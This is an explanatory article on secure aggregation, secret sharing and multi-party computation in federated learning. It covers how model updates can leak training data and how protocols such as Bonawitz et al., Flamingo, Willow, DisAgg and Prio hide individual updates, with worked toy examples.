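# Secure aggregation and private computation as safeguards in AI: how they work, where they fail and how the rules treat them

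## What do model updates reveal, and what is private computation meant to hide?

Secure aggregation is a group of cryptographic protocols that let a server add up numbers from many participants without reading any one participant's numbers. In artificial intelligence it is mainly used in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Secure aggregation belongs to an older and wider field, secure multi-party computation, which deals with any calculation on inputs that no single party may see. Cryptographers began to publish methods for computing on encrypted data in the early 1980s. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016.

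Federated learning keeps raw data with each participant. But participants compute their model updates from that data, and an update can reveal more of it than the participant intended.

### One round of federated learning

The literature calls a participant a client, and the clients that take part in one round a cohort. The server first sends the cohort the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client runs the model on its own examples, measures the error (the loss), works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce it (the gradient), and shifts the weights a little. It then sends back a model update: either the gradient or the total change in its weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts again. If *w* is the current model, *K* the number of clients and Δₖ the change that client *k* returns, the new model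 is

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / *K*.

This formula uses only the sum of the updates, so the server doesn't need to see any individual Δₖ. Secure aggregation relies on this.

In FedSGD, the simplest variant of federated learning, a client computes one gradient over all its data and reports it to the server. In the more common variant, federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes many small steps and reports only the net change. For example, a client that makes five passes over 600 examples in batches of 20 takes 150 steps before it reports.

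*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, drawn from a population of a million to ten billion. Between 50 and 5,000 of them join each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A device will probably take part only once, and the operator has to expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out before it ends. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations with reliable machines and known identities, which can take part in every round. Google's Gboard keyboard is the usual example of cross-device training. As an example of cross-silo training, the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) describes health institutions that trained a model on brain tumours together because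 no single location held enough data.

Google has since moved Gboard to a different design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that phones, which used to upload gradients, now upload encrypted training data to protected hardware on the server side. Google had already widened its definition of federated learning in 2024 so that it no longer depends on which machine does the training. Secure aggregation concerns the older design, in which phones send only updates.

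### Why an update can expose an example

The clearest leak is in a linear layer, the most basic component of a neural network. Such a layer takes an input *x* and computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *W* holds the weights and *b* the biases. Let δ stand for the error term, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as *y* changes. For one example, the chain rule of calculus gives

gradient of *W* = δ*x*ᵀ and gradient of *b* = δ.

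Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one number, and the bias gradient contains that number. Suppose the input is (3, 5, 2) and the error term for one neuron is 0.2. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.0, 0.4) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly (3, 5, 2). If this is the first layer of the network, the input is the client's raw data.

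Adding a second example, with an input of (1, 0, 4) and an error term of 0.3, changes the result of the same division to (1.8, 2.0, 3.2), a weighted mixture of the two inputs. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with images, recovering a single image from a neuron that only that image activates and a blend from a neuron that two images activate.

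Language model updates can also leak a client's words through the model's first layer, the embedding, which stores one row of numbers per word or word fragment. In many models, only the rows for words in the client's text receive a gradient, so the non-zero rows show which words the client used, but not their order.

### How well reconstruction works

Simple division fails in deeper networks, so attackers search for the data instead. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) started with random noise as a guess at the client's example and its label, computed the gradient this guess would produce, and repeatedly adjusted the guess to reduce the squared distance between that gradient and the real one. They recovered almost identical copies of small images, including handwritten digits and faces, and most of the wording of three sentences from the gradients of BERT, an early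 language model. Until then, many engineers had assumed that gradients were safe to share.

The test conditions favoured the attack. The networks had random, untrained weights, and for the image tests Zhu and colleagues also replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with the smoother sigmoid and removed the strides that layers use to shrink an image. Adding noise to the gradients stopped the attack only at a level that cut accuracy on one image benchmark from 76.3% to 45.3%. Deleting more than about a fifth of the gradient's entries also stopped it.

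Later research tested how well these attacks work on models that people actually deploy. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study for images. Its tests favoured the attacker, with a single image per update, a single training step and full knowledge of the label. Among five modern image classifiers in their standard form, the attacks recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T. They recovered faint traces of colour from two others and little but noise from the remaining two. Adding a second image to the batch made the reconstruction from Swin-T fail as well. The attacks failed completely on three object detectors, which locate things in a picture, when clients trained them in the normal way.

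Two other studies also found limits to these attacks. Guo and colleagues found that a single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 network than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18, and that several local training steps made recovery harder still. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed the attacks and ran their own experiments in *SoK*. They found that the attacks succeed only early in training, and that even a simple measure such as rounding the gradients defeats them.

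These findings cover only known attacks on particular models. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and left out attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the client's data, which can make reconstruction considerably stronger. They also warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. This matters because hospitals are among the most likely users. Estimates of leakage also affect real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project on readmission after heart failure that got no extension after the data-protection authority concluded that its model weights might expose patients' information.

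For text, the trend favours the attacker. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) reports recovery rates of up to 92.9% on BERT-type models. Its method still worked with dropout, a standard training technique that disturbs the gradient by disabling neurons at random. *SOMP* (2026) reports the largest gains over earlier attacks when passages are long and batches are larger, conditions that protect images. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the best recent results as near-perfect. Du and colleagues' earlier judgement that the threat to language models was limited now looks out of date. Text is probably vulnerable partly because it comes from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker can compute the gradient of a candidate sentence and check whether it fits, whereas a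 guessed pixel can only be more or less close.

So an organisation cannot conclude from published research that its own updates are safe. Even if an attacker cannot reconstruct a picture from an update, they may still be able to use it for membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Cryptography is meant to hide the update regardless of the model, the batch size or how clever the attack is.

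### Splitting a secret into pieces

Much of that cryptography starts from secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing about it until someone combines enough of them to restore it.

Additive sharing is the simplest kind of secret sharing. To split the secret 10 into three shares, its owner works modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of a sum. The owner draws two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 37 and 81, and chooses the third so that the total is 10 modulo 100. Here the third is 92, because 37 + 81 + 92 = 210. Someone who holds only 37 and 81 learns nothing about the secret, because the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different secret.

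Secrets split this way can also be added without being reassembled. If a second owner splits 25 into 50, 60 and 15, three helpers can each add one piece from each owner, which gives 87, 41 and 7 (modulo 100). These results add up to 135, which is 35 modulo 100, so the helpers have computed 10 + 25 without any of them seeing either secret.

*Privacy by Design*, a guide from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), works through a similar sum for three companies, one of which splits 40 into −66, 38 and 68. The guide uses ordinary whole numbers, which are easy to follow but protect the secret slightly less well, because pieces drawn from a limited range can give some indication of its size. Doing the arithmetic modulo a fixed number avoids this problem.

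In additive sharing, losing one piece loses the secret. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by making the secret the height of a line at *x* = 0. To share 10, the owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 10 + 3*x*. The pieces are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 16 and 19. Any two points determine a line, so any two pieces recover the secret. From 13 and 16 the slope is 3, and one step back from 13 is 10. A single piece reveals nothing, because a line can be drawn through that point and any possible secret. For this to hold exactly, the slope must be random and the arithmetic must use a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, where division by any nonzero number works and a single piece makes no secret likelier than another. To require *t* pieces instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1. Tolerating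 missing pieces matters a good deal when the clients are phones that drop out.

### Four techniques for private computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without learning anything beyond that result. In many MPC protocols, the parties work on secret shares, adding them as above and exchanging extra messages to multiply. Secure aggregation is MPC where the result is a sum.

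Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted values, so a server can add up updates that it cannot read. Someone must still hold the key that decrypts the total. Joseph Near and David Darais point out in *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, that this key-holder must refuse to decrypt single updates and must not collude with the server, unless the clients split the key among themselves.

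A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Gboard's new system depends on TEEs, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limitations.

Differential privacy uses added noise to set a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. In the usual definition, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection and usually a less accurate model.

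### Protecting the inputs and protecting the output

The first three techniques hide the inputs while the computation runs, which is called input privacy. Differential privacy limits what the finished result reveals, which is called output privacy. Having one kind of privacy does not provide the other.

The result of a private computation can reveal a participant's input even when the protocol itself leaks nothing. Suppose two companies run a flawless MPC protocol and learn that their figures total 100. The company that put in 40 now knows that the other put in 60. AEPD therefore asks for more than two participants. In its example of three companies with a total of 180, the one that holds 40 learns only that the others hold 140 between them.

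The same applies to a trained model, which is also an output. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted sensitive data such as social security numbers from trained language models. Hiding the updates would not have prevented this, but training with differential privacy did. Conversely, a server that collects readable updates and adds noise before publishing the model protects the output but can still read every input.

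The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), a British government post written with NIST, describes output privacy as preventing an adversary from learning "anything about the training data" from the model. Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee, because it limits the influence of any one person's data but a useful model still has to reveal something about the data as a whole. The noise it adds also reduces accuracy more as models grow, although NIST reports that language models pre-trained on public text lose little accuracy when fine-tuned with differential privacy.

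### Who might attack

Cryptographers prove a protocol secure against a stated attacker, and a proof against a weak one says little about a strong one.

The mildest case is an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but studies every message. Most of the reconstruction experiments above assume one. A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. For example, it can send clients a doctored model with an extra linear layer, tuned so that each neuron responds to a single example, which makes the exact division described earlier possible again. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind attacks from 0, for access to basic facts such as the model and the gradient, to 5, for malicious behaviour. They consider the top level unrealistic because clients could easily detect the tampering, and Guo and colleagues agree. That conclusion depends on someone on the client's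 side checking, which is plausible for a hospital but much less so for the owner of a phone.

Clients can attack too, because each knows its own update and receives the new model, so it can work out the average of everyone else's updates. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, used this average to recover exact sentences, mainly from one family of language models, so even a total can leak training data. Clients may also collude with one another or with the server, and *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a proposal for a new aggregation protocol, includes both in its threat model. If every client but one colludes with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total to get the remaining client's update, and no protocol that reveals an exact sum can prevent this.

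Ordinary encryption of the connection protects against outsiders who intercept traffic between client and server. Other outsiders obtain the finished model, as any customer might, and only output protection helps against them.

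## How can a server add up updates it cannot read?

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so each client can hide its own update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server adds everything up. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a protocol for phones, and most later designs either refine that protocol or try to avoid its overhead.

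Phones make secure aggregation harder. They cannot contact one another directly, so every message between them passes through the server, which must not be able to read their updates. Any phone may lose its connection partway through the process. An update can contain millions of numbers, so a phone on a metered connection cannot send several copies of it.

### From decimals to whole numbers

Masks, like secret shares, use arithmetic modulo a fixed number, but updates consist of decimals such as −0.37, so each client first converts its update to whole numbers. Suppose every entry lies between −1 and 1 and the clients agree on steps of 0.1. Adding 1 and dividing by 0.1 turns the range into 0 to 20, and −0.37 becomes 6.3, which the client must round. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (Meel, Ulukus and Tamo, 2026) uses stochastic rounding, in which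 the client would pick 6 with probability 0.7 and 7 with probability 0.3. The result is right on average, so rounding errors tend to even out across many clients.

The modulus, *R*, must exceed the largest possible total, or the sum will wrap around and be wrong. If there are *K* clients and each entry runs from 0 to *M*, the smallest safe modulus is *R* = *KM* + 1. With three clients and a maximum of 20, that is 61, so the modulus of 100 in the example below is large enough. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, each masked entry takes up 26 bits. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding caused a negligible loss of model quality with a modulus of 2³² or more.

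Clients with more data usually count for more in the average, and a plain sum can handle this too. Each client multiplies its gradient by its number of examples and includes that number as an extra entry in its update. The server then divides the sum of the weighted gradients by the total number of examples, without learning how many examples any one client has.

### Masks that cancel

Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the mask cancels out in the sum.

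A mask has to be as long as the update, so sending a separate one to every other client would take far too much traffic. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the same mask using a pseudorandom generator, a function whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers.

The server relays all the clients' messages, so they use Diffie-Hellman key agreement to agree on the seed without revealing it. A toy version uses the public numbers 5 and 23. Client 1 picks the secret 7 and publishes 5⁷ modulo 23, which is 17. Client 2 picks the secret 3 and publishes 5³ modulo 23, which is 10. Client 1 then raises 10 to the power 7, client 2 raises 17 to the power 3, and both get 14 modulo 23. The server sees 17 and 10, but to find 14 it would have to work out one of the secrets. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible for today's computers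 at the sizes real systems use.

Each client also adds a self-mask, which it shares with nobody at this stage. If *x*ᵤ is the update of client *u*, *b*ᵤ the seed of its self-mask, *s*ᵤᵥ the seed it shares with client *v*, and *G* the pseudorandom generator, then client *u* sends

*y*ᵤ = *x*ᵤ + *G*(*b*ᵤ) + Σ_{v>u} *G*(*s*ᵤᵥ) − Σ_{v<u} *G*(*s*ᵥᵤ)  (mod *R*).

In this example, three clients each have a single-number update, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The expanded pair masks are 30 for clients 1 and 2, 12 for clients 1 and 3, and 45 for clients 2 and 3.

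| Client | Input | Self-mask | Pair masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | +30 +12 | 58 |
| 2 | 7 | 60 | −30 +45 | 82 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | −12 −45 | 60 |

The third message is 9 + 8 − 12 − 45 = −40, which is 60 modulo 100. The server can't learn anything from a single message, because with suitable masks any input could have produced it. The three messages add up to 200, which is 0 modulo 100. The pair masks cancel in this sum, but the self-masks, which total 79, remain. Subtracting 79 from 0 gives 21 modulo 100, which is 5 + 7 + 9.

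To undo the conversion to whole numbers, the server subtracts 10 from the total for each of the three clients and multiplies the result by 0.1. This gives −0.9, the sum of the original entries −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1.

### When a client drops out

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on its masks but before sending its message. The server receives 58 and 82, which add up to 140. The masks 12 and 45 are still in that total because client 3's message would have subtracted them. The server has to subtract them itself, along with the self-masks 11 and 60, which gives 140 − 11 − 60 − 12 − 45 = 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

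If client 3 drops out, the server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with it. But another client may drop out before answering, which would require another recovery, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with secret sharing. Before anyone sends an update, each client splits two secrets among the cohort: the private key behind all its pair masks and the seed of its self-mask. Any *t* clients can restore either secret, so recovery works as long as *t* clients remain. The server can then combine a missing client's restored private key with the other clients' public keys to recompute all of that client's pair masks.

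The self-mask protects client 3's input if its message arrives late. Without a self-mask, the message would be 9 − 12 − 45 = −48, or 52 modulo 100. By the time it arrives, the server has recovered 12 and 45 to repair the sum. The server can add them back and get 109, which is 9 modulo 100, the client's exact input. A slow connection is enough to expose the input this way, even if the server doesn't cheat.

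With the self-mask, the late message is 60. Adding back 12 and 45 gives 117, or 17 modulo 100, which is the input plus a self-mask that the server does not know, so any input is still possible. If the server also learned that the self-mask was 8, it could subtract it and recover the input, 9. The other clients therefore give the server shares of a client's private key if its update is missing, or shares of its self-mask seed if the update has arrived, and an honest client never gives both.

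Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia had already combined pair masks and self-masks in a 2011 protocol for smart electricity meters. In that design, the remaining clients sent the actual leftover masks, so each recovery message was almost as long as an update, whereas a secret share is short. The protocol also could not continue if one more client dropped out during recovery.

### The protocol in order

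The complete protocol consists of these steps:

1. **Keys.** Each client creates two key pairs, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. It sends the public keys to the server, which passes them on to the cohort.
2. **Shares.** Each client draws a seed for its self-mask and splits this seed and its private masking key into shares. It encrypts each share for the client that is to hold it and sends the shares through the server.
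3. **Masked updates.** Each client computes its masks with the clients that completed the previous step, and sends its masked update.
4. **Agreement.** The server sends the remaining clients a list of the updates that arrived. Each client signs the list, and the server passes the signatures round. Only protection against a malicious server requires this step.
5. **Unmasking.** Each remaining client sends the server its shares of the self-mask seeds of the clients on the list, and its shares of the private keys of clients that dropped out after sharing them. The server restores the secrets, recomputes the masks and removes them from the sum.

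At every step the server waits for a set time, and it continues only if at least *t* clients have answered.

### What the proofs cover

Bonawitz and colleagues show that, in the honest-but-curious case, a server that pools everything it sees with fewer than *t* clients gets no usable information beyond those clients' inputs and the sum of everyone else's. Their proof shows that a program given only those inputs and that sum could imitate everything the group sees, and no efficient test could tell the imitation from the real messages. If fewer than *t* updates arrive, the group does not learn even the sum. A group of clients without the server learns nothing about the other inputs from the protocol's messages, whatever its computing power.

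A malicious server could pretend that clients have dropped out, and could tell different clients different things. The proof for this case requires the agreement step and a higher threshold. If *C* of the *K* clients collude with the server, the condition is

2*t* > *K* + *C*.

To get clients to act on two conflicting lists, the server needs *t* signatures on each, or 2*t* in all. Each of the *K* − *C* honest clients signs only one list, and each of the *C* colluding clients may sign both, so the server can collect at most *K* + *C* signatures. It cannot get enough if 2*t* is larger than *K* + *C*.

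In a cohort of 100 with no colluding clients, *t* must be at least 51, and up to 49 clients can drop out. With 33 colluding clients, *t* must be at least 67, and no more than 33 can drop out. Protecting against more colluding clients therefore means tolerating fewer dropouts. A malicious server can also exclude honest clients by claiming that they dropped out, so an honest client's update is not guaranteed to be mixed with those of the whole cohort. With 33 colluding clients and a threshold of 67, it is guaranteed to be mixed with those of at least 33 other honest clients.

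The proof also requires that clients have a trustworthy way to check one another's public keys, or at least that the server distribute the keys honestly. Without either, a server could invent all the other members of a cohort and receive all of a client's shares. The proof treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography. It covers only privacy, so a malicious client can still distort the total or make the protocol fail.

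### How the work grows

In the 2017 protocol, each of the *K* clients exchanges keys and secret shares with every other client. For an update with *m* entries, each client expands *K* − 1 pair seeds and one self-mask seed into masks of length *m*, which takes work that grows with *K* × *m*. Splitting its secrets into shares adds work that grows with *K*². Each client's traffic grows only with *K* + *m*, because keys and shares are short and it sends the long update once. The server relays an encrypted message from each client to every other, which means 249,500 messages for 500 clients and 999,000 for 1,000.

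Clients that drop out create the most work for the server. The server recomputes one self-mask for each client whose update arrived, but for each client that dropped out, it recomputes a pair mask for every client that stayed. If 100 out of 1,000 clients drop out, the server recomputes 900 self-masks and 100 × 900 = 90,000 pair masks, each as long as the update. In the worst case, its computation grows with *K*² × *m*, where *K* is the number of clients and *m* is the length of an update.

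Most of the pairs are unnecessary. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) have each client exchange masks and shares with only a few others, its neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the cohort size, so multiplying the cohort by ten adds only a fixed number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours each, for example, 1,000 clients form 10,000 pairs instead of 499,500. In the honest-but-curious version, a billion clients can take part with the same workload per client as a thousand clients in the 2017 protocol.

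Having few neighbours creates new risks. If dropouts break the network into separate groups, the masks cancel within each group and the server gets a total for each one. A client's neighbours also hold all the shares of its secrets, so it loses its protection if enough of them collude with the server. If a tenth of a large cohort colludes, and a client has 20 randomly chosen neighbours, any 11 of whom can restore its secrets, the chance that enough of them are colluders is about seven in ten million. Designers can reduce that chance further by adding neighbours.

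Despite this protection, a malicious server may learn the totals of several separate subsets of the cohort, as Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flamingo*. In their example, with 5,000 clients of which a fifth drop out and a fifth collude, the server can learn two of these totals.

### Keeping secrets for more than one round

Training repeats the sum hundreds or thousands of times, and in both protocols clients have to create and share new secrets for every round. Suppose client 3 drops out of one round and the server restores its private key. If client 3 uses the same key in the next round, the server can recompute its pair masks. Because client 3 sends an update this time, the other clients also release its self-mask, so the server can remove all the masks and read the update.

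Flamingo, a protocol by Ma and colleagues, needs only one setup for all of training. Each pair of clients keeps a long-term secret and combines it with the round number to compute a new seed for each round. Learning the seed for one round does not help the server find the next one. The server never reconstructs the long-term secret, because clients hand over encrypted seeds instead of shares of their private keys.

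A small, randomly chosen group of clients, the decryptors, can decrypt these seeds only by working together, because each holds a share of a single decryption key. In every round, each client in the cohort sends its masked update, the encrypted seeds of its pair masks and encrypted shares of its self-mask seed, and can then leave. The decryptors compare signed lists of who is online and stop if too few clients remain or if the remaining clients are not well enough connected. If the lists agree, the decryptors help the server recover the pair seeds of each missing client and the self-mask seed of each remaining one.

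Clients also no longer need to ask the server who their neighbours are, because they calculate the links for each round from a random number that everyone received at the start. With Flamingo, a malicious server can obtain only one total per round instead of several. If at most a fifth of the clients drop out and a fifth collude, that total includes at least 60% of the cohort.

Sending everything in one step also makes the result more representative. Protocols with several steps tend to lose phones with weak batteries or poor connections, so the model learns more from people with better phones. Ma and colleagues count better representation, along with speed, as an advantage of Flamingo.

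In exchange, clients have to trust that dropped-out and malicious decryptors together make up less than a third of the total. Flamingo also requires a directory with the public keys of every client that might take part, and it fixes each round's cohort in advance, so new phones cannot join whenever they have data.

### One message from each client

Fixed cohorts suit phones poorly because phones become available when they happen to be charging and idle. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a server that hears from ten suitable phones per second. Gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the earliest may have left by then. Pair masks make this wait unavoidable unless the system chooses the partners beforehand, because a client cannot compute its masks until it knows who else is taking part. According to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*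 (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but the need for phones to stay online through several steps has limited its use.

In Willow, each client encrypts its update with its own key instead of using pair masks. The scheme uses a form of homomorphic encryption in which both the messages and the keys add up, so the server can decrypt the sum of the updates with the sum of the keys and never needs an individual key.

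A toy version, far too small to be secure, works modulo 1,000 with the public numbers 347 and 51. Each client multiplies 347 by its key, adds 51 times a small random number (the noise), and adds its input. Client 1 has key 3, noise 1 and input 5, so it sends 1,041 + 51 + 5 = 1,097, or 97 modulo 1,000. Client 2 has key 2, noise 2 and input 7, so it sends 694 + 102 + 7 = 803. The server adds 97 and 803 to get 900. It then obtains the sum of the keys, 5, and subtracts 5 × 347, which is 735 modulo 1,000, to get 165. Dividing 165 by 51 removes the noise and leaves a remainder of 12, the sum of the inputs. The noise is needed because one short key hides a long update, and without noise the server could solve a set of simple equations for the key.

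In Willow, each client encrypts its key for a committee of decryptors and sends the encrypted key with its update. The server adds up the encrypted keys, and the committee decrypts only their sum for the server. Because the keys are short, the decryptors' work doesn't depend on the length of the update. It grows only with the size of the committee and the logarithm of the number of clients, whereas a decryptor's work in Flamingo grows in direct proportion to the number of clients. Willow also needs no directory of clients' public keys.

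Willow is secure only if fewer than half of its decryptors are malicious. If the server may also be malicious, a second committee, the verifiers, must check that the encrypted total includes each contribution only once and that the server has not submitted keys from only a few clients. A majority of the verifiers must be honest.

Clients could also collude to expose a single client's key. A client that sees the others' encrypted keys could try to submit a combination that cancels all but one of them, so that the "total" is that one key. Willow requires each client to prove that it knows the key it has encrypted, which is meant to prevent this. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in Willow's original security argument, because the client's proof has to meet a stricter condition than Willow required. The WillowFold protocol closes this gap. It also makes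 the committee's total work grow with the logarithm of the number of clients, rather than in proportion to that number as in Willow, Flamingo and One-shot Private Aggregation.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's *OPA* (2024) describes a closely related design, One-shot Private Aggregation. It also uses masks whose keys can be added together, and a random subset of clients again serves as the committee. But each client splits its key into shares and sends one to every committee member, whereas in Willow it encrypts the whole key under a public key that the committee has created in advance. Each committee member adds up its shares, and the server uses the results to remove the combined mask. The server can finish once enough clients and committee members have answered. Mehmood and colleagues object that the heavier cryptography shifts the burden elsewhere, since the work of clients and server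 grows with the length of the update and the size of the committee.

### Sharing the update itself

DisAgg, a protocol by Mehmood and colleagues, uses no masks. Each client splits its update into secret shares and sends one encrypted share to each member of a small group of clients called Aggregators. Each Aggregator adds up the shares it receives and sends the server a single combined share. The server puts these combined shares together to get the sum of the updates.

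DisAgg packs many entries of an update into one polynomial, which makes each share much shorter than the update. Suppose any 50 of 60 Aggregators can restore the sum, and up to 10 can collude without learning anything. Each polynomial then has room for 50 − 10 = 40 entries, so a share of an update with 100,000 entries contains 2,500 numbers. The client sends 60 shares, or 150,000 numbers, which is one and a half times the length of its update. If each share were as long as the update, the client would send 60 times that length.

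Aggregators carry the heavier load. With 1,000 clients, each Aggregator in this example would receive 2.5 million numbers, and its traffic grows with the length of the update, unlike a Willow decryptor's. Even so, Mehmood and colleagues report a 4.6-fold speed-up over One-shot Private Aggregation for 100,000 clients on 5G connections with updates of 100,000 entries. DisAgg's protection is narrower than Willow's because it assumes an honest-but-curious server. The server picks the Aggregators, so a malicious server could pick clients that collude with it.

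### The least that any protocol needs

Information theorists have worked out how far some of these costs could fall in principle. They look for perfect secrecy, which holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analyse *K* clients, of which up to *T* collude with an honest-but-curious server, and assume that nobody drops out. Measured in lengths of one update, they prove that

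- the clients together must upload at least *K*, which is one update each;
- they must generate at least *K*(*K* − 1)/(*K* − *T*) of random key material;
- they must send one another at least the same amount to distribute the keys.

They also give a scheme that achieves all three minimums at once, using only keys that pairs of clients share.

If two of ten clients collude, the eight honest clients need seven updates' worth of randomness that the colluders do not know, because they have eight updates to protect and the server may learn only one total. The eight form 28 pairs, which provide exactly that much if each pair shares key material a quarter as long as an update. Nobody knows in advance which clients will collude, so all 45 pairs among the ten need the same amount. The total is 11.25 updates' worth, which matches the formula. The 2017 protocol uses 45 full-length pair masks, but perfect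 secrecy requires that many only if eight of the ten clients collude.

Practical protocols send far less key material than this minimum because they exchange short seeds and protect only against attackers with limited computing power. Yi and colleagues' scheme would help them by giving them fewer masks to expand. The minimum for uploads leaves less room for improvement, because a client in the 2017 protocol already uploads a masked vector no longer than its update, apart from the extra bits that prevent overflow. This helps to explain why later protocols concentrate on reducing setup, waiting and recovery.

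Dropouts make perfect secrecy harder to achieve and sometimes impossible. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion Resilience*, study clients that reach the server through relays, with a trusted party handing out the keys. They assume that at least *U*₀ relays survive, each with at least *V*₀ clients, and that up to *T* clients may collude. They prove that secure aggregation is possible only if *U*₀*V*₀, the smallest number of surviving clients, is greater than *T*. Otherwise the colluders could supply all the recovery messages themselves, compute one total with a given client and another without it, and subtract to get that client's update. Meel and colleagues' scheme, which has no relays, also needs more survivors than colluders.

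Even when aggregation is possible, recovery messages get longer as the number of colluders approaches the number of surviving clients. After sending its masked update, each client must send a recovery message at least *V*₀/(*U*₀*V*₀ − *T*) times as long as the update. With three surviving relays (*U*₀), four surviving clients under each (*V*₀) and four colluders (*T*), the minimum is half the length of the update. With ten colluders, it is twice the length.

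## What changes when the computation is split among several parties?

Most of the complexity in the protocols above comes from relying on a single server that sees every message. Clients have to mask their updates and then help the server remove the masks. With two servers under separate control, a client can instead split its update into two additive shares and send one to each. This makes the protocol much simpler, but privacy now depends on the two operators never pooling what they receive. Parties that hold shares can also multiply and compare hidden numbers as well as add them, so they can run or train a whole model on data that none of them can read, though this takes much more computation and communication.

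### Two servers and one sum

The same three clients have inputs 5, 7 and 9, and the arithmetic is modulo 100. Client 1 draws the random number 37 for server B and sends server A the difference, 5 − 37, which is 68. The other two clients draw 81 and 60 for server B and send server A 26 and 49. Server A's shares add up to 43 and server B's to 78. The two partial sums add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100.

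Dropouts hardly matter in this design. If client 3 disappears before it sends anything, the servers leave it out, their partial sums become 94 and 18, and the total is 12. There are no leftover masks to remove, and the servers only have to make sure they add up shares from the same clients.

Two full-length shares would double a client's upload, but one share consists of random numbers, so a short key can replace it. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses this shortcut for model updates. Each client agrees on a key with the second server once, before training starts. In every round, the client and that server each expand the key and the round number into the server's share, and the client sends only the other share, which is as long as the update. The design is meant to protect honest clients even if one server cheats and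 colludes with some of the other clients, provided the two servers do not collude.

### Prio and its proofs

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a full system built on this idea for collecting statistics from phones, cars and browsers. Apple and Google were then using randomised response, in which each phone flips its yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability. This needs only one server, but the flips that protect privacy also make the count less accurate. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh calculate that if 1% of a million phones have a sensitive app and each phone flips its answer with probability 0.49, the company would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that nobody has the app. Prio gives the exact count. It hides each answer as long as one server is honest, even if an attacker controls all the other servers and many of the clients.

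Prio works as follows:

1. Each client encodes its value, splits the encoding into one share per server, and sends the shares together with shares of a proof that the value is well formed.
2. The servers check the proof together, without seeing the value.
3. If the proof passes, each server adds its share to a running total.
4. Once enough clients have reported, each server publishes its running total, and these partial sums add up to the result.

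Without the proof, a client that should report 0 or 1 could send shares of 1,000 instead. No server would notice, since a share of 1,000 looks as random as a share of 1. The servers could test the hidden number *x* by checking that *x*(*x* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. They can do the subtraction on their shares, but the multiplication is harder. The client knows *x*, so it does the multiplication and sends shares of the result. The servers then only have to confirm that the client multiplied correctly.

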